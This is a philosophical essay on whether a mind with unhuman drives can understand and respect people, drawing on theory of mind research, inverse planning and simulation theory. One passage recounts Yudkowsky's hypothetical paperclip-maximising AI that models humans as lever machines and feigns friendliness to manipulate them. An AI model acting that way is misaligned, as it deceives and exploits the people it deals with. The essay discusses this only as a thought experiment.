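# Can a being with very unhuman emotions understand and respect other minds?

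## The question and its terms

Mentalising is attributing beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others, and using these to explain and predict their behaviour. Psychologists also call it theory of mind, and philosophers often call it mindreading. Nearly every adult does it all day without noticing, as when a man sees his neighbour stop at the gate and pat her pockets, and assumes she wants her keys and thinks she left them indoors. Many philosophers and psychologists hold that people do this partly by drawing on their own minds, including their emotions. If they are right, a creature whose emotions differed enough from human ones might mentalise badly or not at all. Whether it could respect the people it did understand is a separate question.

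### A being that arranges stones

A being with very unhuman emotions might, for example, have arranging stones in ordered heaps as its strongest drive. It might feel no fear, grief or affection, yet reason and remember at least as well as a person, speak the local language and live in an ordinary town. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) invents a species with a similar passion. Its members agree that nothing matters more than correct heaps, though none of them can explain what makes a heap correct. (The heaps they approve of contain prime numbers of pebbles.) Yudkowsky's creatures all share this passion, whereas the stone-arranger has to get along with people who do not care about heaps and who own many of the stones.

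One of these people is Ruth, a widow who has laid a row of beach stones along her husband's grave. The stone-arranger wants those stones for a heap. Whether it can understand and respect Ruth is at least three separate questions.

One question is whether a being with very unhuman emotions can predict what a person will do from her beliefs and desires. It might work out that a woman visits a grave on Sundays, that she thinks nobody touches it between visits, and that she will search the churchyard if the stones on it are gone.

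People who ask whether the being can "genuinely" understand what she feels usually mean something more than prediction. They may mean only that it recognises her state as grief and sees why a missing stone would hurt her when a missing flowerpot would not. Or they may mean that it knows what grief is like for the person who has it, which is more demanding. A being could meet the first standard and fail the second, so a yes or no means little until the speaker says which standard applies.

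Respect here means giving weight to another's standing, choices and claims when deciding what to do, and not only because they bear on one's own goals. Suppose the stone-arranger leaves Ruth's row of stones alone only because she would call the police. It is then treating her wishes as an obstacle, much like a locked gate. It respects her if it treats her ownership of the stones, and her wish that they be left alone, as reasons not to take them even when nobody would find out.

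Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the next. A florist can predict Ruth's Saturday order from what she wants and what she believes about the shop's opening hours, with no idea what she feels. Understanding feelings does not guarantee respect either. A practised bully is good at humiliating people partly because he knows a good deal about humiliation, and psychopathy is the standard clinical case of understanding people's feelings without respecting them. A person can also respect someone whose feelings he cannot read, for example by keeping a promise to them. But respect needs at least a little mentalising, because nobody can give weight to a choice without recognising that somebody has made one.

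### Mentalising and the false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from a study of a chimpanzee. In *Does the Chimpanzee Have a Theory of Mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) proposed that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this system of inferences a theory because nobody observes mental states directly and because the inferences can be used to predict behaviour. Their subject, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee named Sarah, watched videotapes of a human actor struggling with a problem, such as bananas hung out of reach. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and was correct on 21 of 24 trials.

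Premack and Woodruff considered the possibility that Sarah was only choosing what she herself would do in the actor's place. They called this the "empathy" view, using the word more narrowly than most people do. They tested it by changing the actor. When the man on the tape was Keith, her favourite trainer, Sarah picked the good outcome eight times out of eight. When he was a man she showed no affection for, she picked it twice out of eight, and otherwise chose photographs of failure or mishap, such as one of him lying on the floor with cement blocks strewn over him. If she was considering only what she would do herself, her choices should not have depended on who was in trouble. One interpretation they offered was that she was picking what she would like to see happen to each man, though she might not have chosen to inflict any of it. If this is right, the first experiment on theory of mind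 included a case of understanding what someone is trying to do without wishing him well.

Sarah may not have been thinking about minds at all. In the simplest version of this alternative, which Otterski gives in *Mindreading*, someone who sees a hand move towards a cup can predict that it will pick the cup up merely because hands that move towards cups usually pick them up. Three philosophers who commented on the chimpanzee paper, Daniel Dennett, Gilbert Harman and Jonathan Bennett, independently suggested tests that would be hard to pass without grasping another's point of view. One such test involves a false belief, because predicting what someone will do from their belief then gives a different answer from predicting it from the facts.

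Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into a test for children in 1983, and the best-known version uses two dolls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves it to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. A child who goes by where the marble is will answer "the box". So will a child who understands that Sally wants the marble but assumes that Sally knows whatever the child knows. A child who keeps a separate record of what Sally believes, and combines it with what she wants, will answer "the basket". As controls, the experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check whether a child who fails has followed the story. A child could also pass the test by using only the rule that people look where they last put things.

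Most children begin to pass false-belief tests at around four. When Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith ran the Sally-Anne version in 1985, 85% of typically developing four-year-olds passed, as did 86% of children with Down syndrome but only 20% of autistic children, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind*. Newer tests track where infants look, which requires less language and memory, and the results have persuaded some researchers that the ability appears in the second year of life. These tests all concern belief, so a child can pass without knowing how Sally will feel when she finds the basket empty.

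### Reading a feeling, sharing it, caring and respecting

Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) polled more than forty specialists for *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution* and found no term whose definition they all accepted. Ninety per cent agreed to define mentalising as the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others. The panel recommended retiring "cognitive empathy", psychologists' name for understanding another's mental states without necessarily sharing them, because it largely overlaps with mentalising. It also preferred "mentalizing about affective states" to "affective theory of mind" as the term for working out what another is feeling, whether or not one feels anything oneself. Quesque and colleagues expected people to keep using the older terms out of habit.

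Affective empathy, by contrast, means feeling something like what another feels because they feel it. Sympathy means being moved by another's good or ill for their sake. Affective empathy, sympathy, affective theory of mind and respect can each occur with little or none of the others, as the following example may show. Ruth stands by a row of stones at a graveside on a cold Sunday. She has told everyone who asked that she wants the stones left as they are.

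A salesman of memorial plaques uses affective theory of mind when he sees from Ruth's face that she is at her lowest and picks that moment to approach, hoping to earn his commission. A young man at the next grave feels affective empathy. His throat tightens, and he knows he has caught her sorrow, but he dislikes the feeling and hurries off, kicking two of the stones aside. Ruth's cousin, warm and cheerful in the car, has sympathy for her. He takes her stillness for habit and has no idea what she feels, but he worries for her sake about her chest in this weather, so he later throws the stones away to give her one less reason to come. The groundskeeper respects her. He can't tell what she is feeling, feels nothing himself, and doesn't much care how her life goes, but he clips the grass around the stones by hand every week because the plot is hers and she asked him to.

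The young man's case is not quite pure. Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer proposed a definition of empathy with four conditions, which researchers still use in work such as *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*. The empathiser is in an affective state, the state resembles the other's, observing or imagining the other's state caused it, and the empathiser knows that the other is its source. The last condition excludes a baby who cries because another baby is crying, which psychologists call emotional contagion. It also means that anyone with affective empathy has already attributed some feeling to the other person, so affective empathy involves a little affective theory of mind.

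Karsten Stueber's account of sympathy helps explain the cousin's case. In *Empathy*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he notes that sympathy does not require a matching emotion and that a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to prompt it. Shared feeling can turn into mere personal distress, as it does in the young man. The word "empathy" entered English only in 1909, so David Hume and Adam Smith used "sympathy" for much of what "empathy" now covers.

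*Welfare and Rational Care* (Darwall 2002) distinguishes a person's good from what she herself values, and this distinction separates the cousin from the groundskeeper. The cousin is concerned with Ruth's good, while the groundskeeper defers to her choice and would do so even if he thought it a poor one.

The stone-arranger, by stipulation, cannot share Ruth's grief. The example leaves open whether it could have any of the other three.

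### Two accounts of how people do it

Theory-theorists hold that people understand minds by applying a body of knowledge about how mental states work. This knowledge resembles the everyday physics that leads people to expect a falling apple to hit the ground. For example, people who want a thing tend to look where they believe it is, so if Sally wants the marble and believes it is in the basket, she will look there. Most of this knowledge is tacit, and the reasoning is usually quick and automatic. Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik and others think that children build it up much as scientists do, revising it when predictions fail, while Leslie and others think that it matures in an innate mental module devoted to psychology. On this account, whether the stone-arranger could understand other minds depends on whether it could come to have this knowledge.

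Simulation theorists hold that people understand other minds chiefly by running their own mental processes on imagined inputs and attributing the result to the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates this with chess. To guess her opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's position, beliefs and aims, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. She needs no general theory of how chess players think, because she uses her own decision-making. This doesn't imply goodwill, since she may only want to win. The stone-arranger could simulate Ruth in this way only if its mental processes were enough like hers.

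Many simulation theorists now accept hybrids of the two accounts. Some philosophers reject both accounts for at least some cases and think people directly see certain emotions and intentions in a face or gesture.

### Alien, absent, and more or less

An emotional profile consists of which drives and emotions a being has, what triggers them, and what they move it to do. Two beings can differ in any of these. A creature that felt fear just as people do, but only at the sight of a lopsided heap, would have a familiar emotion with a strange trigger. It could draw on its own fear when thinking about a frightened neighbour, which the stone-arranger cannot do because it has no fear.

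The stone-arranger's drives are alien, but they give it something to pursue and something to lose. It makes plans and sees them fail when a child kicks over a heap. Perhaps that gives it a way to approach Ruth's loss by analogy, or perhaps a ruined heap is nothing like a dead husband. The example combines a drive that people lack with the absence of several emotions that people have, and these invite different objections that need separate answers. One objection is that the stone-arranger could not grasp Ruth's grief because it lacks those emotions. The other is that its devotion to heaps would make it unintelligible to anyone else.

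Emotional differences can also be of degree or of kind. A bold man and a timid one differ in degree, and the bold man can try to imagine the timid man's fear as a stronger version of his own. Someone who has never been afraid differs from them in kind, because he has no fear of his own to start from. Stueber points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such a person might know that someone else is afraid without knowing what that is like. He also reports the view that people understand one another's experiences better the more similar their own have been. If that is right, a large enough difference of degree may hinder understanding about as much as a difference of kind.

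### The positions

On one view, a being can understand minds without having human-like emotions. The stone-arranger could learn how Ruth's mind works as it might learn anything else, and its own drives would affect how it used that knowledge, not whether it could acquire it. Those who think people understand others mainly by simulating them disagree. They expect a being without grief to predict Ruth badly whenever grief moves her, because it has no grief of its own to use in the simulation. Others argue that even if the being predicted Ruth perfectly, it would not thereby know what she feels, because some feelings can be known only by those who have had them.

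A more radical objection is that it might be unclear whether the stone-arranger has a mind with which to understand anyone. According to the principle of charity, we can interpret someone only if we take them to be largely rational and largely right, and we might not be able to see a being with completely alien drives that way.

The disagreement about respect is older. Philosophers who follow Hume and Smith make fellow feeling central to morality, and some of them would expect a being without affection to treat Ruth as just another object. Philosophers in the Kantian tradition base morality on reason instead, so in their view a stone-arranger could feel nothing for Ruth and still acknowledge that the stones are hers.

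## The case that a mind can be modelled without sharing its drives

The stone-arranger has no grief with which to simulate Ruth's, but Eliezer Yudkowsky would not expect this to stop it from predicting her. In his essay *Sympathetic Minds* (19 January 2009), he accepts that people predict one another by using their own brains. He thinks they do this because of the sort of brain they have, and that other sorts of mind could predict people in other ways.

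### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts from mirror neurons, which fire both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another animal perform it. He takes them as a clue to how one brain can predict another. People came to understand gravity and cars by observing the whole, then the parts, and then building a theory from scratch. Yudkowsky thinks brains are so complex that no human would find good hypotheses about them this way within a lifetime. But everyone already has a brain remarkably like the one she wants to predict. She can make her own brain behave in a similar way and treat the result as a hypothesis about the other person, which Yudkowsky calls "empathy".

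Yudkowsky uses "sympathy" for smiling when someone else smiles and hurting when someone else hurts. Empathy, in his sense, lets a person predict others, while sympathy also changes what she wants, because another's pain is now unpleasant for her too. He guesses that sympathy began between mothers and children, or between siblings. What an animal's relatives wanted was usually related to their reproductive success, so an animal that winced when they winced would help them in many different situations. An abstract desire for relatives to get what they want would have required the brain to contain some definition of wanting, whereas the mirroring machinery was already there. Sympathy then proved useful with allies too, since an animal that winces when its friends wince will avoid making them angry. Yudkowsky suspects, but isn't sure, that humans sympathize with each other by default.

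Psychologists would call Yudkowsky's "empathy" mentalising by simulation, and his "sympathy" mostly affective empathy with a motive to help. Ruth's cousin, who worries about her chest but has no idea what she feels, has sympathy in the ordinary sense but not in Yudkowsky's.

Using one's own brain is only one way to predict another mind. As Yudkowsky writes, "You don't need to become your shoes to understand your shoes." Human brains cannot rewire themselves quickly. A person in a dark room, for example, can't temporarily use her visual cortex for hearing. A computer program can move its resources from one job to another almost at once, so an artificial intelligence would not need to put its own mind into a human-like state to predict a human. It could build a separate model of the human, using different algorithms if those worked better, and keep the model's contents apart from its own thoughts.

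Yudkowsky's example is an agent that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and is too weak to get them without human help. It models people as parts of its environment, works out how they will react to stimuli, and does whatever will make them favour it later. It might even smile when it made paperclips, if that helped it to manipulate someone who thought of it as a friend. To show how such an agent sees a human, Yudkowsky suggests imagining oneself as a machine with levers, some of which produce coins while others might fire a bullet. The machine has internal states, so the agent has to pull the levers in the right order.

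Yudkowsky allows that many evolved aliens might have sympathy. He concludes that those without it might trade with us, keep treaties out of fear of reprisal, and perhaps cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but would see us only as means to an end. This last point needs the further premise that only shared feeling could lead a being to give weight to what others want, which is a claim about respect rather than prediction.

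The essay gives little detail on how an agent would predict a mind by modelling it "directly". Its account of why humans need empathy might count against the stone-arranger, which has no human brain to experiment with. If no person could work out a brain from the outside in a lifetime, neither could a creature that thinks no faster. But the stone-arranger doesn't need a theory of Ruth's whole brain to predict that she will search the churchyard. It only needs a much coarser description of what she wants and believes. It can also learn from the people it lives among, who talk about their minds all day.

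### Inferring what Mira wants

Inverse planning is a method for getting that coarser description. It infers an agent's goals and beliefs by finding which ones would make its actions likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, compare it to vision, which reverses computer graphics by working back from an image to the scene. An observer similarly reverses planning by working back from actions to the goals and beliefs that produced them.

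Suppose Mira walks past a nearby café that sells only tea to a farther one that sells tea and coffee. An observer who knows both menus is trying to work out which drink she wants. Let the drink she wants be worth 3 to her and any other drink 0, with 1 subtracted for the extra walk. The far café is then worth 3 − 1 = 2 whichever drink she wants, while the near one is worth 3 if she wants tea and 0 if she wants coffee.

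People don't always take their best option, so the observer assumes that the chance of a choice is proportional to exp(value), where exp(v) means the number e (about 2.72) raised to the power v. This makes better options more likely without ruling out worse ones. The chances that Mira goes to the far café are then:

P(far | wants coffee) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

P(far | wants tea) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(3)) = 7.39 / 27.47 = 0.27

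These figures go from desires to actions, and Bayes' rule reverses the direction. If the observer began by thinking tea and coffee equally likely, then after seeing her walk to the far café:

P(wants coffee | far) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.27 × 0.5) = 0.77

The observer can now better predict where Mira will go tomorrow. Before seeing her, it would have given her a 0.57 chance of going to the far café. If her tastes stay the same, the chance is now 0.77 × 0.88 + 0.23 × 0.27, or 0.74.

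This calculation doesn't use the observer's own drives. The 3 and the 1 describe what Mira cares about and how much she minds walking. Someone who hated coffee would get 0.77 from the same numbers, and so would the stone-arranger, even if it had never been thirsty. A person could also use the method to model the stone-arranger, by giving a high value to flat grey stones and a low one to everything else.

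Mira may also be mistaken about something. Suppose it is half past four and the near café is open until six, but Mira might think that it shuts at four. If she thinks it is shut, it is worth 0 to her whichever drink she wants, and the far café is worth 2. She will then go to the far café with probability 0.88 even if she wants tea, and will walk past an open door with tea behind it. An observer who thinks she is as likely as not to have the hours wrong has four hypotheses to compare:

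| Mira wants | She thinks the near café is | Chance that she goes to the far café | Probability after seeing her go there |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | open | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| coffee | shut | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| tea | open | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| tea | shut | 0.88 | 0.30 |

The chance that she wants coffee is now only about 0.6, because a mistake about the hours would explain her walk equally well. Suppose she then reads a sign with the right hours and still walks on to the far café the next day. The mistake can no longer explain her walk, so the chance that she wants coffee rises to 0.83. Throughout, the observer has to separate Mira's beliefs about the hours from its own knowledge of them, as a child has to do with Sally's belief about her marble.

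### Experiments with aliens and food trucks

In a 2009 study, Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements fit this kind of calculation. In the first experiment, 16 participants watched a dot move through a simple maze with three marked goals and judged, at various points, where it was heading. The experimenters told them that the dots were members of an intelligent alien species, that the aliens could not pass through walls and that each was moving towards a goal, but nothing about what the aliens felt. Participants still drew fairly subtle conclusions. When a dot went round a wall that had a gap in it, for example, they thought it less likely to be heading for a goal that it could have reached more quickly through the gap.

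In another experiment, 23 participants predicted which route an alien would take from a new starting point. If the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to pass through the same spot, they expected it to do so again. An inverse-planning model that allowed for intermediate goals matched their ratings with a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match.

The maze model assumed that the aliens knew their surroundings. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a hungry student leaves his office on a campus where at most two of three food trucks can park on any day. He can see the Korean truck, but he walks past it and round a building to look at the other space, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. Participants inferred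 that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so participants could not have reached this answer by assuming that people want whatever they walk towards.

Across 73 such scenarios, the model's estimates correlated with participants' judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The model used the same exp rule as the café example, but multiplied the values by a number that sets how reliably the agent takes its best option. If that number were 2.5 in Mira's case, her first walk would have given 0.93 for coffee instead of 0.77. When the researchers changed the model so that the student could not be wrong about where the trucks were, the correlation for desires fell to 0.72 and the one for beliefs disappeared. A rule based only on how he moved, with ten weights fitted to the data, did about as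 well as the full model on beliefs but clearly worse on desires. That rule also did worse in a second experiment, in which 176 participants had to work out where three hidden food carts were from someone's search.

A program with no appetite therefore reproduced people's judgements about a hungry student fairly closely. This is good evidence that something can make such judgements without sharing the drives involved. It is weaker evidence that the judgements are correct, because the student was a triangle on a screen and the researchers scored the model against what other people thought he wanted. The experiments also don't show that people make these judgements without drawing on their own minds. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out that an observer could work backwards from actions to goals using either a theory of how rational agents plan or its own planning process. Even in the second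 case, the observer would be drawing on its own ability to plan, not on its own taste in food. The stone-arranger also makes plans, so it could use its own planning process in the same way.

Grief may be harder to model than a choice of lunch. The food-truck model holds the student's desires fixed for the whole episode, whereas Ruth's grief might change what she wants, what she notices and how carefully she plans, all within an afternoon. An observer could add variables for these, but it would have to think of them first. In the café example, the observer started with a list of two drinks. The stone-arranger's list might not include wanting to be near someone who has died, and Bayesian updating can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that isn't on the list. Someone who had grieved would already have that hypothesis, which is roughly why Yudkowsky thinks people need empathy.

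There are other ways to fill in the list. *AutoToM* (2025) describes a system that proposes its own model of which mental states matter in a situation, adjusts it, and then does inverse planning, so researchers don't have to write a new model for every case. The stone-arranger could also ask people why they visit graves.

### The woman who wants the opposite

All these calculations assume that the agent tends to choose what is best by its own standards. *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) describes this as the premise that lets an observer find the correct mental states among infinitely many possible explanations. The philosopher and AI researcher Stuart Armstrong objects that behaviour alone can't justify this premise.

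Another woman might have Mira's values with the signs reversed. Mira wants coffee, so for this woman coffee is worth −3, tea is worth 0, and the extra walk is a small pleasure worth 1. The near café is therefore worth 0 to her and the far one −2. She is also perverse. The chance that she makes a choice is proportional to exp(−value), so she tends to pick whatever is worst for her. The chance that she goes to the far café is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)), or 0.88, the same as for Mira. If the observer had included her in its list, Mira's walk would have been equally strong evidence for her and for the woman who wants coffee. Watching for another year would not help the observer tell them apart, because the two women make every choice with the same probability.

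Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the objection general. They divide an explanation of someone's behaviour into a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, meaning what the person does in every situation. The observer knows the whole policy and wants to recover p and R. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. One can always define a planner that produces the same policy whatever reward function it receives. So everything Ruth does is compatible with any goals, provided she is irrational in the right way.

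Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the pair of planner and reward function, and some absurd pairs are among the simplest. In one, Ruth has no preferences and just behaves as she does. In another, she wants, at each moment, exactly what she is doing. Each takes little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account is longer because it has to specify how, and by how much, she falls short of her own goals. For instance, it would have to include how far an irrelevant number raises the price she will pay for wine, and why it raises the price she will pay for chocolate by more. Reversing all the signs in the sensible account adds almost nothing to its length, so we cannot use simplicity to determine whether Ruth loves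 or hates what she seems to love.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann claim that sensible accounts are much longer than the shortest ones, but they call this a conjecture and offer only informal arguments for it. The sign reversal is better supported and is enough to cause trouble, since it assumes only that the language can express "the opposite of" briefly.

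The result doesn't count against the stone-arranger's ability to predict Ruth. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict a person perfectly, and show that the observer might still not know what the person wants. This matters a great deal for respect. Suppose two stone-arrangers have both studied Ruth for years. One thinks she wants the stones left on the grave, and the other thinks she wants to be rid of them but is hopeless at getting what she wants. Both expect her to come on Sunday and to search the churchyard if the stones are gone. If each then decided to give weight to her wishes, the second would take the stones away.

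Ruth's human neighbours face the same difficulty, since they too have only her behaviour, including what she says, to go on. Yet people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often match. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these "normative assumptions".

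### Where the assumptions could come from

Armstrong thinks people get them from being human. In *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning*, he proposes that humans have an evolved "empathy module" that works much the same way in everyone, so people mostly agree about what a person's motives are, and that person mostly agrees with them. The module also misfires, which is why people attribute motives to the wind and the stock market. He infers that its judgements come from human evolution, not pure logic. If humans met aliens, each side would probably judge the other's motives in ways the other thought wrong, however much information they had. If he is right, the stone-arranger would have trouble judging human motives, because it has no such module.

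One reply is that someone could build the assumptions in. The food-truck program assumes that people tend to choose what they want, without being anything like a person. That assumption rules out the perverse woman who hates coffee. The stone-arranger could reach the same assumption on its own, since it chooses stones because it wants them and could suppose that other agents do likewise. Its resemblance to Ruth would be very slight and involve no shared emotion.

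The assumption is only roughly true, because people go wrong in systematic ways as well as at random. If Mira is trying to give up coffee but buys one every day out of habit, an observer who treats her lapses as random noise will become more confident each day that she is getting what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention earlier work that handles particular weaknesses, such as giving too much weight to the near future, by inferring them alongside the person's preferences, but somebody has to suggest the weakness first. The food-truck researchers could leave out five of their 78 scenarios because no rational agent would have taken those paths, but the stone-arranger also has to account for the days when Ruth makes no sense to it, and grief may produce many of them.

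Another reply is that Mira could tell the observer what she wants and believes. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) shows how to include statements about belief in the same kind of calculation. Its model covers every combination of an agent's possible goals and starting beliefs. To interpret sentences such as "The key is more likely in box 1 than 2," it represents degrees of belief by dividing a fixed number of units among the possible states of the world. With three units and two possibilities, open and shut, Mira could give the near café a 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1 chance of being shut. An observer who hears that she thinks it more likely shut than open can rule out 0 and ⅓.

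A commenter on *Anthropomorphisation vs value learning* thinks that aliens could learn what human motivation is in the same way that people learn what a doorknob is, from a few clear examples and without a special mental module for it. The aliens would need plenty of general information about humans and perhaps ten clear, labelled cases. For example, a person in a normal state of mind who says "I want to do X" is probably motivated to do X. The aliens would also need to sort the world into roughly the same kinds as we do, but their own motives could be nothing like ours. They would still find some cases borderline, as people do.

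Armstrong answered that doorknobs exist in the world, whereas goals are interpretations we put on agents, and two very different interpretations may be equally valid. The commenter responded with the example of a new factory worker who learns from a colleague when a machine is "flooping". A flooping machine often makes a certain noise, or has a loose belt or a gear out of place. No definition covers every case, but after enough examples the worker can usually tell when the machine is flooping.

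I think the commenter has the stronger argument about learnability, because the examples supply what Armstrong and Mindermann say is missing.

Their result applies to an observer who has only behaviour to go on, and a label such as "this is a case of wanting" provides further information. But the aliens would have to trust the labels, so they would need some idea of when people mean what they say.

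Armstrong imagines how that could go wrong. An alien visitor belongs to a species that is most sincere in public and under strong emotion, and she concludes that humans are too. She finds plenty of evidence for this. People praise the powerful in public, obey them, and mock them only in private, so she takes the praise as genuine and the mockery as a social ritual. When someone takes her aside and calmly explains her mistake, she agrees out of politeness but ignores the explanation, because she doesn't take calm private remarks seriously.

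The story is a good warning, but the visitor goes wrong by assuming that humans resemble her own species. A visitor with no prior view of when humans are sincere could find matters people had reason to lie about, and compare their public and private statements with the facts. This would work less well for wishes than for facts, because there is no independent record of what Ruth wants. Still, a visitor who had learned when Ruth tells the truth about everything else would have some reason to believe her about the stones.

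The observer might also look at how the target works inside. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She can call, so that they compare hands, or fold and let him win. She calls. She may want the money, and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that she will probably lose. These goals are opposites, but both lead her to call. If the observer could see that her decision procedure used the cards and ignored Bob's manner, it would conclude that she wanted the money.

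This works only if the observer knows which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob. With a human brain, somebody has to establish which processes are estimating, wanting or being pleased. Armstrong holds that even someone who knew an agent's whole algorithm could not work out its goals without further assumptions. Knowing how Ruth's brain works would give the stone-arranger more to interpret, but it would still need people to tell it what some of the parts were for.

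None of these replies removes the need for assumptions, but they weaken the idea that an observer can get them only by resembling its target. Evolution may have given them to people, but that doesn't mean nobody else can acquire them. A program has some because its designers built them in, and a newcomer to a town could learn many more from the residents. An observer's understanding of Ruth depends on whether its assumptions are true of her, however it acquired them.

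It is less clear how many of them an observer would need. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a minimal set would be enough and that data could supply the rest. If so, the stone-arranger might learn them in an afternoon. If there are thousands, most of them as fine-grained as the difference between chocolate and wine, then human observers have a large advantage, because they get many of them without trying and could not write them all down. The stone-arranger would then have the most trouble understanding the things about grief that nobody in the town had thought to mention.

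## The case that people understand others by using their own minds

Simulation theorists would say Ruth's neighbours seldom need anyone to explain grief to them, because their own minds grieve in much the same way. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern form of the theory in separate articles in 1986, and Alvin Goldman became its best-known defender. Two critics, Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, illustrated it with an aeroplane. An engineer who wants to know how a plane will behave in bad weather can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, or she can build a model of the plane and see what happens to it. Simulation theorists think each person already has such a model of other people's minds, because their own mind works in a similar way.

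The stone-arranger's mind is a poor model of Ruth's, which may make understanding her much harder for it, or impossible.

### Goldman's procedure

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank stands outside a café. He wants a beer and believes that the café sells it, and his decision-making system turns this desire and belief into a decision to go in. Suppose a friend across town, who isn't thirsty, wants to predict what he will do. She pretends to have his desire and belief and lets her own decision-making system work on them. The result is a pretend decision to go in, which she doesn't act on because she is running the system "off-line", disconnected from action.

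Goldman divides this into three stages. The friend runs the simulation, recognises by introspection that the result is a decision, and then judges that Frank has made that decision. Goldman counts only the judgement as mentalising, because a person can imagine or feel something without thinking that anybody else does.

The friend also has to keep her own beliefs and desires out of the simulation, which Goldman calls quarantining them. If she can't stand beer, her dislike may lead her to predict that Frank will walk on. Simulation theorists expect such egocentric errors to be common because quarantine takes effort. People do make these errors. For example, they tend to assume that others know what they know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

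The procedure can also run from behaviour back to its causes. Spaulding's *Simulation Theory* calls this retrodictive simulation, and the forward kind projective simulation. A neighbour who sees Ruth on her knees in wet grass might imagine what could lead him to kneel there, such as having dropped a ring or wanting to straighten the stones. This is the same task as inverse planning, but he uses his own mind instead of the formula the food-truck program used.

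Goldman calls all of this high-level simulation, which is usually conscious and voluntary and relies on imagination. Low-level simulation is automatic. For example, someone sees a disgusted face, her own disgust system becomes active, and she attributes disgust to the other person, often without being aware of the first two steps.

Gordon thinks Goldman's friend can imagine being Frank, much as an actor becomes a character. She doesn't need to imagine herself in Frank's situation, inspect her resulting mental state and attribute it to him. To find out whether Frank believes the café is open, she asks herself, while in the role, whether it is open. On Gordon's view, people often understand others without introspecting or applying concepts such as belief and desire.

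Heal limits simulation to cases in which one mental state gives a reason for the next. If Frank wants sushi and believes he can get it by phoning a certain restaurant, his friend can follow his reasoning to the decision to phone. But if he has taken an unfamiliar drug, she can't work out its effects by reasoning as he does, and needs information about what the drug does to people. Heal also disagrees with Goldman, who treats the theory as a hypothesis for psychologists and neuroscientists to test. She holds that we can know without experiments that simulation has a substantial role in understanding people.

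### Running the wrong system

The objection to the stone-arranger comes from simulation theorists' reply to Daniel Dennett. In 1987, Dennett pointed out that if he pretended to be a suspension bridge and wondered what he would do when the wind blew, his answer would depend on what he knew about physics. He asked why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. If it isn't, simulation is just theorising. Goldman and Heal replied that pretending to be a bridge requires a theory because a bridge is nothing like a person. But two human minds are alike in the relevant ways, so a person can start the same process in her own mind and let it run.

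This reply defends simulation by making it depend on similarity. Spaulding makes the dependence explicit by distinguishing two kinds of replication. In abstract replication, one system can match another's results without working the same way, as when a calculator and a person both get 5 from 2 + 3 by different means. A working model rocket is a concrete replication, because we can use it to predict what a real rocket will do only if it reproduces the rocket's parts and how they relate. Spaulding argues that only concrete replication should count as simulation, because otherwise the word would cover almost any process that reached the right answer, including theorising.

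The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that a simulator must assume that people are psychologically similar, which is itself a theoretical assumption. One reply is that the similarity has to exist, but the simulator doesn't have to believe in it. But then the simulator may not notice when the similarity is missing. Simulation theorists hold that people start by attributing their own current states to others and adjust only when they see a relevant difference. A stone-arranger that worked this way would start by assuming that Ruth had laid out the stones because she was planning a heap.

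A being that simulates another mind could try to correct for the differences between them by changing the situation it imagines. Whether this works depends on how the two minds differ. Suppose a loose dog frightens a timid man to 8 out of 10 and a bold man to 2. If the bold man imagines meeting the dog, he will underestimate the timid man's fear. He can correct this by imagining something that would frighten him four times as much, such as a bear. But to choose the bear, he has to know that the timid man is about four times as fearful as he is, and he can't learn that from his own fear system.

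For someone who never feels fear, S(x) = 0 for every x, so imagining a larger animal doesn't help. Changing the input can't make a mechanism produce an output it is incapable of producing. Even if one of its possible outputs is right, the simulator needs some other way to know which input leads to it.

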